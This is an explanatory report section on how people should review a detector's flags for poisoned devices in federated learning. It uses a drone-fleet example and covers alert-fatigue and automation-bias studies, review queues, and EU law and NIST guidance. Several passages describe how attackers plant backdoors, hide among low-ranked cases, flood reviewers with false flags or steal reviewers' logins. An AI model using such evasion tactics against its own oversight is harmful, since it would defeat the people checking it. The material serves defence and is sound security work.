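*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how people cope when most alarms are false. Volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities, deciding whether to pass each one to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false ones. The table's shares of false alarms passed on are calculated from the reported averages.

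| Result | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms passed on, average | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms passed on, average | 28% | 23% |
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the share of true alarms caught was not statistically significant. Precision fell sharply, but this doesn't show that people judged worse, because the second group had so few true alarms to find that its precision would have been only about 31% even if it had judged exactly as the first did. The slower work is clearer evidence of a burden, but the session lasted about an hour, so it provides little evidence about the effect of weeks of false alarms.

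That longer-term problem is alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes it with three measures: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Fatigue sets in when one or more of these exceeds what the centre can tolerate. Overloaded analysts then suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity or rely too much on the software's own score. A tired reviewer at the drone company might start dismissing every flag from the coast, which would let an attacker there poison the model unchecked.

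In the drone example, about 9% of the company's flags are correct, which would be unusually high by the standards of network security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports field measurements, cited by Ndichu and colleagues, in which only about 0.01% of one centre's daily alerts related to true attacks.

### What a second look is worth

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) also measured unaided judgement, this time among professionals. In this randomized trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The 52 analysts who worked without AI recognised 82% of one set of malicious emails, but also called 35% of harmless ones malicious. The payment scheme encouraged this caution by awarding four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious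 email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

The table compares two tests from the performance analysis with a hypothetical reviewer who judges flagged drones as accurately as these people judged alarms and emails. The comparison assumes that each check makes errors independently of the detector.

| Check after one flag | Poisoned drones that fail | Honest drones that fail | Probability that a failing drone is poisoned |
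|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement as in the alarm experiment (86% false) | 69% | 23% | 22% |
| Judgement as in the email trial | 82% | 35% | 18% |
| Accuracy on held-out pictures | 50% | 2.3% | 67% |
| Fresh attestation | 90% | 2% | 81% |

The first two rows cover logins and emails rather than drones, so they are only a rough guide. They still suggest that a person who only rechecks the available evidence adds far less than a good test does. The reviewer contributes mainly by choosing which test to run and supplying facts the server lacks.

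Fieldwork in a security operations centre, described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), supports this division of work. Analysts spent much of their effort collecting evidence from separate systems, but their decisions depended on their knowledge of the organisation. The researchers therefore built an AI assistant that gathered the evidence and left the decision to the analyst. For a flagged drone, such an assistant could fetch the flight plan, maintenance record and test results before the reviewer opens the case.

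### When software advises the reviewer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer's screen should therefore make it as easy to reject the software's advice as to accept it.

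Automation bias seems weaker among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts and realistic tasks. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker bias. Many of the other six paid online workers for tasks they had no stake in.

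Bono's trial shows that it also matters whether analysts are told an email is malicious or harmless. In one group, 56 analysts saw an AI system's verdict and reasons for each email. Bono planted one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "harmless" verdict in each analyst's queue.

| AI verdict | Analyst's response | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Recognised the email as malicious | 82% | 88% |
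| Malicious, wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correct | Recognised the email as harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | Missed a malicious email | 17% | 46% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts uncritically. The trial found no significant difference for these verdicts, but each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Wrong "harmless" verdicts had a much clearer effect. Analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had cleared, compared with 17% when they saw no verdict.

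With the AI system, analysts also found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the system made no errors, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. About 83% of this gain came from putting suspicious emails first and sparing analysts the emails that the AI had cleared. Bono recommends leaving cleared emails out of the queue entirely, because analysts mostly agree with the AI about them. The figures also support giving reviewers a sample of cleared cases without revealing the verdict. In the trial, analysts who worked that way caught 83% of the AI's wrong clearances.

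*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists related remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The software can show a range instead of a single figure, and managers can audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the recommendation. In an experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The drone company could test its reviewers the same way, using drones whose condition it already knows, and count how often wrong advice leads them to change a correct answer.

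### A hundred flags a day

If the company's drones complete one round a day, its detector produces about 108 flags a day, of which nine or ten are correct. Reviewing all the flags at 20 minutes each takes 36 hours, a full day's work for between four and five people.

Two reviewers who work eight hours a day can settle 48 cases a day between them, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After five days, 300 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged drone will wait more than six days for review. If every flagged drone keeps training until its review, the poisoned ones continue to affect the model. If the server excludes every flagged drone instead, the honest ones can't contribute to the model while they wait.

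Much of this work may be repetition. In the earlier example with recurring errors, 90 honest drones with unusual data cause most of the false flags. If the company opens one case per drone and adds later flags to that case, it still opens 108 cases on the first day, but only about 26 on the second and about 18 on the third.

| Day | Cases left, one per flag | Cases left, one per drone |
|---|---|---|
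| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 38 |
| 3 | 180 | 8 |
| 4 | 240 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 |

When the same honest drones are wrongly flagged again and again, the repeated flags are weak evidence, but merging them into one case per drone reduces the reviewers' work. Merging helps much less if different honest drones are flagged each day. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports a similar effect in network security, where detection rules without a limit on repeated alerts cause significantly more work. A verdict on a drone still needs an expiry date, because an attacker may hijack the drone after a reviewer clears it. The company could reopen the case after a month, or sooner if the drone's updates change.

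Automatic triage would shorten the queue further. If it sent reviewers 80% of the poisoned drones and one in 20 honest ones, the rates in Bono's simulated queues, they would see about 13 cases on the first day instead of 108. Reviewing those would take about four hours, but the software would clear about two poisoned drones without anyone looking at them.

### Which cases come first

If the two reviewers pick 48 of the 108 cases at random, they will see about four of the nine or ten poisoned drones. A good ranking raises that number. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings on eight sets of security alerts, assuming that analysts work down the list until their time runs out. It measured each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

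| Ranking | Average AUROC | Poisoned drones among the first 48 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Severity of the alert | 0.72 | 6.9 |
| Five signals combined | 0.92 | 9.1 |

The last column applies these scores to the drone example, assuming that the risk scores of poisoned and honest drones follow normal distributions with equal spread. With the best ranking, two reviewers would see nearly all the poisoned drones that the detector flagged, without help from the other two or three. The ranking may do worse in practice, because seven of the eight data sets came from test networks and the attack in the eighth was also simulated.

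Among single signals, the variety of alerts from one machine within an hour performed best, averaging 0.87. Rarity did worse than chance on average, at 0.31 to 0.48 depending on the period. An operator who has the most unusual devices reviewed first may therefore gain little, and in distributed learning the reviewers would spend most of their time on honest devices with rare data.

Ranking by suspicion alone also ignores how each device is currently being treated. A review helps most where that treatment is likely to be a harmful mistake. The expected harm of waiting is *pL* per round for a drone still in training and (1 − *p*)*D* for an isolated one. The next table uses the earlier harm values, with *L* = 9, and *D* = 1 for excluding an ordinary drone, 5 for excluding a coastal one and 20 for grounding.

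| Case | Probability of poisoning | Expected harm per round of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal drone, excluded | 39% | 3.05 |
| Ordinary drone, excluded and grounded | 90% | 2.10 |
| Ordinary drone, still in training | 9% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary drone, excluded | 39% | 0.61 |

The coastal drone now comes first, although the grounded drone is far more likely to be poisoned. If reviews take different amounts of time, the company should divide each case's expected harm by its review time. A three-hour review of the coastal drone would then rank below a 20-minute review of the drone still in training.

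Reviewers may never reach the lowest-ranked cases, and a cautious attacker would try to stay among them. Reserving a few reviews a day for randomly chosen cases counters this and also shows whether the ranking works.

When reviewers are busy, fewer cases are worth reviewing. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the state of the queue. In the earlier calculation, a review costing 30 units was worthwhile when the probability of poisoning was between about 3% and 70%. If a long queue doubles the cost, the range narrows to between about 7% and 40%. Simulations in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also suggest that sending tired reviewers every case can let more danger through than sending them a selection, although this result depends on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire.

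### What the reviewer needs to decide

Operators who cannot check an alarm tend to either accept all alarms or ignore them all, according to earlier research cited in the false-alarm experiment. A case file should therefore contain the evidence as well as a score. Puppala also recommends recording which model, policy and device readings led to each automatic action, so that people can review the action after an incident.

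The file should state how uncertain the estimate is and the downsides of each option. There is little evidence on how best to show this. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a trial with 40 participants to test whether confidence displays that reflect how harmful each type of error is improve decisions, but leaves running it to future work.

The reviewer also needs a deadline, and the system needs a default that applies if nobody answers. For example, in *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, an analyst has only a limited time to examine a suspicious payment before it goes through. If the operator sets no default, the effective default is to keep a flagged device in training.

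The expected-cost rule can set both a deadline for the reviewer and a default action if the deadline passes. Suppose again that the harm from a poisoned drone starts at 9 units and grows by 9 each round. For an ordinary drone with a 9% probability of poisoning, keeping it in training has an expected cost of 0.81 in the first round and 1.62 in the second, while excluding it costs 0.91 per round. The reviewer therefore has one round to answer, and the server should exclude the drone if no answer arrives by then.

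A file for a coastal drone might look like this, with the harm growing in the same way:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The updates changed on the day the drone moved to the coast. It passed a fresh attestation. Sample pictures show salt damage. |
| Uncertainty | The probability of poisoning is between 1% and 5%. The detector has seen few coastal drones. |
| Cost of each option | Excluding an honest drone costs 5 units per round. Keeping a poisoned one costs 9 units in the first round and 9 more in each later round. |
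| Deadline | The end of round 10 |
| Default | Keep the drone in training until the deadline, then exclude it. Let it keep flying. |

The deadline is based on the 5% estimate. At that probability, round 11 is the first round in which the expected harm of keeping the drone exceeds the harm of excluding it.

Isolation also needs a deadline, or an honest device may stay excluded because its reviewer is away. If nobody has examined an excluded drone after three rounds, the system could pass the case to a second reviewer and request a new attestation. For a hospital, where exclusion and halting do much more harm, the operator should name a person on duty instead of relying on an automatic default.

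### Attacks on the oversight itself

A person who can isolate any device, or let it back in, is a valuable target. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analyse human oversight the way security specialists analyse a computer system. They start from four conditions for effective oversight and ask how an attacker could undermine each. The table matches these with the main protections they propose.

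| Condition | How an attacker could undermine it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer understands the system and the effects of intervening | Falsify the readings or hide the records | Encryption, intrusion detection, and open records of the software and training data |
| The reviewer can intervene | Overload the network or gain higher permissions | Traffic filtering and intrusion detection |
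| The reviewer controls their own actions | Steal the reviewer's login or threaten the reviewer | Training, and a safe way to report threats |
| The reviewer wants to reduce the risk | Offer a bribe or place an insider in the job | Rules on conflicts of interest and a duty to disclose them |

They also recommend red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They analysed a generalised system on paper and offer the list as a minimum, so their work doesn't show which protections work best. Poor working conditions can also weaken reviewers' motivation, so an overloaded queue is a security problem as well as a source of delay.

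An attacker can exploit that queue without access to the reviewers' computers by making many honest devices look suspicious. The false flags can hide a real attack or delay its review until the default applies. If the default is to keep flagged devices in training, the poisoned drone stays in, while a default of excluding them lets the attacker remove honest drones. A sudden rise in flags should therefore raise a separate alarm and suspend the usual defaults until a senior person has looked at the whole group.

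An attacker with a stolen login could ground the entire fleet or readmit a hijacked drone. The company can limit the damage by requiring a second person's approval to halt more than a few drones or to readmit any drone that failed an attestation. It should also store the log of these decisions where reviewers cannot change it, since Ditz and colleagues warn that anyone able to alter the log can hide what they did.

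## Who may order isolation, and what do laws and standards require?

The drone company owns both the server and the aircraft, so it can exclude any drone from training or ground it, and only has to decide which employees may give the order. In other systems, different parties often own the shared model and the devices, and no one party can take both actions.

| Party | What it can usually do alone | What usually needs somebody else's agreement |
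|---|---|---|
| Operator of the shared model | Discard a device's updates | Halt a device it does not own |
| Owner of the device | Stop the device or withdraw it from training | Make the operator accept its updates or restore an earlier model |
| Manufacturer | Warn owners and offer a software update | Disable a device it has sold |
| Consortium | Whatever its members have agreed to | Anything their agreement leaves out |

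### Why a halt needs more permission than exclusion

An operator that discards a device's update changes only how it trains its own model, and the device keeps working. The device's owner may have a claim under a contract, for example to payment for taking part.

Halting the device interferes with somebody else's equipment. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise seriously interrupting such a system intentionally and "without right", which includes acting without the owner's authorisation. To switch off other people's devices, an operator therefore needs the owners' prior consent, normally in the contract, or a specific legal power.

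In split learning, where exclusion can also stop a device's predictions, a consortium should get each hospital's agreement to that before training starts.

### Three questions for the parties to settle

In the study of add-on vehicle devices, Puppala leaves the organisations involved to agree on who can approve a quarantine, who reviews false positives and who is responsible for rolling back the model. These questions are hard to settle because such a device may involve a carmaker, a parts supplier, a distributor, a repair shop, a fleet owner and a driver.

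The table above suggests that the operator can approve an exclusion, while a halt needs approval from the owner or someone the owner has authorised. The owner bears most of the loss from a wrongful halt, and the operator has little reason to look for its own mistakes. The agreement should therefore let the owner start a review of possible false positives and name a reviewer who did not set the detector's threshold.

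Rollback affects every participant, so permission to exclude one device should not include permission to roll back the model. In the hospital consortium, the operator could immediately stop distributing a suspect model. Each hospital would decide when its doctors return to the earlier version, because the hospital is responsible for its patients and the earlier version may be less accurate.

The operator may also be the source of the problem. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that a compromised server can change how much each device counts, send different models to different devices or help a device plant a backdoor. They describe accountability as the ability to identify who was responsible, inspect the evidence and justify the corrective action. A consortium can't do this if a suspected operator holds the only records, so at least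 one other member should keep a copy.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

If an operator wrongly isolates a device and the device's owner loses income, the contract and national law usually determine who pays. The contract should therefore cover both wrongful isolation and failure to isolate.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects whether it is defective. A carmaker that keeps a suspect shared model in its cars could therefore be liable if a car injures someone. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury and for damage to private property, but a company could not use it to recover business lost while its drone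 was grounded.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The drone company is both, while a hospital consortium has to work out which member, if any, is the provider.

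The Act is in force, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Treatment under the amended Act | When Articles 14 and 15 apply |
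|---|---|---|
| Model that inspects power lines | High-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital diagnostic model | High-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a factory machine | The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules | Through those rules, by 2 August 2028 |
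| AI safety component in a car or in a drone's flight controls | Sector rules must take the requirements into account | Only through those rules |
| Phone keyboard | Normally not high-risk | Not at all |

Whether the first row applies depends on what the company says its model is for. Under the amended definition, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that finds cracked insulators before a line falls may qualify, but one that only helps schedule repairs efficiently probably doesn't.

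Systems already on the market before these dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how this applies to a shared model that changes in every round. New parameters alone may not count as a significant design change, but a new task or a new kind of network probably would.

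**Human oversight (Article 14).** Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The article doesn't specify when they should do so. It applies to the high-risk system itself, such as the diagnostic model, but not automatically to the software that looks for poisoning. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The drone company's detector is therefore probably not high-risk, and Article 14 wouldn't require a person to approve each exclusion.

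Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning and model poisoning. In the Act, "model poisoning" means attacks on pre-trained components, whereas federated learning researchers use the term for manipulated updates. Manipulated updates still fall under the broader duty to resist interference. An operator could comply by excluding suspected devices, giving their updates less weight or limiting the size of all updates, provided the measures suit the risk.

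Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a halt. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article applies from the same dates as Articles 14 and 15. The company might have to stop using the shared model on every drone if there were credible signs of a backdoor in it, but probably not because of a single flag with a 9% chance of being right.

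Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law. They normally have at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but 10 for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers report most incidents involving medical devices under the existing medical device rules instead. A flag alone is not a serious incident, and neither is a poisoned update that the server discards in time.

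The European Union postponed part of the Act but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. In practice, the reporting duty will probably begin on the later dates set for those rules.

Article 73 also affects how a provider repairs a model. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring an earlier model or removing a device's influence could destroy evidence of those causes, so the provider should save the poisoned model and the suspect updates before starting the repair. Saving them takes little time and need not delay excluding the device.

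### When the device belongs to a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has applied since 2018, unlike the AI Act's postponed duties.

If the server discards a phone's update, the phone still works as before, so Article 22 is unlikely to apply. The article might apply if an insurer's system automatically quarantined a driver's tracking device and the driver lost a discount, or if a patient's monitor stopped working. The drone company's decisions about its own aircraft normally fall outside the article because they concern equipment rather than a person.

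When Article 22 applies, an automatic decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to contest the decision, give their own view and have a human step in. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions. An operator that automatically halts a patient's monitor therefore needs one of the three grounds for doing so, even if it offers a review afterwards.

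Article 22 may still apply if a reviewer approves whatever the detector recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score is a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a detector's score could count as the decision if the reviewer almost always follows it.

These rules may change. The law firm Garrigues reported that when the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026, a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval.

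The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency produced a briefing on federated learning. It calls the detection and removal of poisoned models the most promising trend in defence, citing one 2024 study. The briefing is weak support for automatic exclusion because it does not discuss the harm from wrongly removing an honest device and states that it is not a policy position.

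The briefing also warns operators not to assume that updates are anonymous, so an operator that stores updates as evidence may be storing personal data and needs a reason and a time limit for doing so. It also notes that device owners generally lack the expertise and resources to secure their devices. An appeal procedure that expects phone owners to rebut a statistical analysis would be useless to most of them.

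### Guidance on containment and evidence

The US standards institute NIST publishes the best-known guide to handling security incidents. The current edition, SP 800-61 revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). NIST intends it for most organisations, regardless of sector or size, and those outside government can follow it voluntarily.

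The guide separates possible signs of trouble from incidents. An organisation declares an incident only when the evidence meets its own criteria, and most of the guide's containment advice applies after that. A flag in distributed learning normally comes before the declaration. If about 9% of the drone company's flags are correct, most flagged drones will never be part of an incident.

One recommendation that applies earlier is that organisations should send machines with known problems, such as malware or unauthorised software, to a separate environment for repair before giving them access. It covers a drone that fails an attestation but not one that only sends unusual updates.

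Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment measures, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They recommend more firmly that staff should also be able to choose and carry out containment by hand. They also advise considering how long a measure will last. Their examples are a workaround that staff must remove within hours, one that lasts up to two weeks and a permanent solution.

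The guide also discusses leaving an attacker active to learn more, which resembles flagging a device and letting it run. Some organisations divert the attacker into a closed test environment and watch. Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access, and they tell response teams to consult their lawyers first. A federated server can protect the shared model from this danger by studying an excluded drone's updates without using them.

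The guide recommends recording what investigators do and protecting those records from alteration. Not every incident needs formal custody procedures for evidence, but the organisation should consider whether a prosecution is possible when it decides what to keep. Staff should also check a backup for signs of compromise before restoring it. For a shared model, that means testing the earlier version and confirming that nobody has altered the file.

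NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a technical reference and doesn't assign anyone the authority to isolate a device.

### Vehicles as an example of a sector rule

UN Regulation 155 binds manufacturers seeking vehicle approval in countries that apply it, including EU countries. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. It must monitor for attacks, respond to threats within a reasonable time and be able to analyse attempted attacks using data from the vehicles. It must also report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year.

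The regulation requires the manufacturer to respond but doesn't require it to disconnect a suspected car. The manufacturer could exclude the car from training, repair its software or keep monitoring it, as long as it can justify the choice to the authority. Changing the model in cars already on the road may count as a software update under UN Regulation 156, which requires manufacturers to manage updates safely and keep records of them.

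Puppala notes that these rules do not always cover add-on devices in the same way as the carmaker's own parts. The maker of a diagnostic plug might therefore have no direct duty under Regulation 155, even though a poisoned plug could affect the same car.

### What a written policy has to settle

None of these laws or guides specifies whether to isolate or flag a device that is only under suspicion, so the operator has to decide that in its own policy. Nelson and colleagues note that most incident response policies name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. If the drone company runs one training round a day, its policy might look like this.

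| Item | Exclusion from training | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two flags in a row, or a failed attestation. Drones with rare data go to a reviewer first. | A flag and a failed attestation, or dangerous flying |
| Authority | The server, for up to 20 drones at a time | The safety manager on duty, with a second person's approval for more than five drones |
| Time limit | Three days, then a reviewer must renew it | One day, then the head of operations must renew it |
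| Notice | To the drone's depot on the same day | To the depot and the pilot at once |
| Appeal | To a reviewer who has not handled the case | To a senior engineer, who answers the same day |
| Reinstatement | A passed attestation and three days without a flag, or a reviewer's decision | A passed attestation, an inspection and a test flight |
| Records | The evidence, the decision and a copy of the model | The same, with the flight data |

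The triggers follow from the earlier calculations. After two flags in a row, the probability of poisoning is about 48% if the detector's errors are independent and about 11% if they recur on the same drones. Both exceed the 10% threshold for excluding an ordinary drone, but only the 48% figure exceeds the 36% threshold for a coastal one. A failed attestation raises the probability to about 31% alone and about 81% together with a flag, which is enough for grounding.

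An excluded drone should be able to return either after three days without a flag or when a reviewer clears it on other evidence, such as a sample of its pictures. One day without a flag would lower a 48% probability of poisoning to about 5%, but the policy requires three because an attacker could behave well for a day. An honest coastal drone that the detector flags in 90% of rounds has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of going three days without a flag, so without a reviewer it could stay excluded indefinitely. The company should also restore the reputation score of any drone it clears, or the next false flag will count more heavily against it.

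Notice can help an attacker, because an insider at the depot who learns exactly which score led to an exclusion can then stay below it. The notice can instead state the general reason, what the drone may still do, when the measure ends and how to appeal. If the company suspects someone at the depot, a senior manager could delay the notice for a fixed period and record why. The depot's reply may settle the case quickly, since its staff know about new routes and damaged cameras.

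When someone other than the operator owns the device, these terms belong in the contract as well as in the operator's internal policy. A hospital, for example, needs to know before it joins a consortium whether the consortium can cut off its predictions, how soon a person will hear its appeal, and whether it must keep paying its share of the costs while it is excluded.

The records should let somebody else reconstruct each decision. Puppala's design stores the model version, the risk score, the age of the last attestation, the number of repeated signature checks, a measure of the local model's drift, the rule that applied and the result. The company should also record who approved the action and when. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Stored updates may need a shorter retention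 limit if they contain personal data, unless they are evidence in an open case.

The policy should also say when the company will review its triggers. Puppala warns that thresholds need to be reviewed whenever operating conditions change. For example, if the company sends 50 more drones to the coast, it should measure the detector's false positive rate on their pictures before it lets the server exclude any of those drones.
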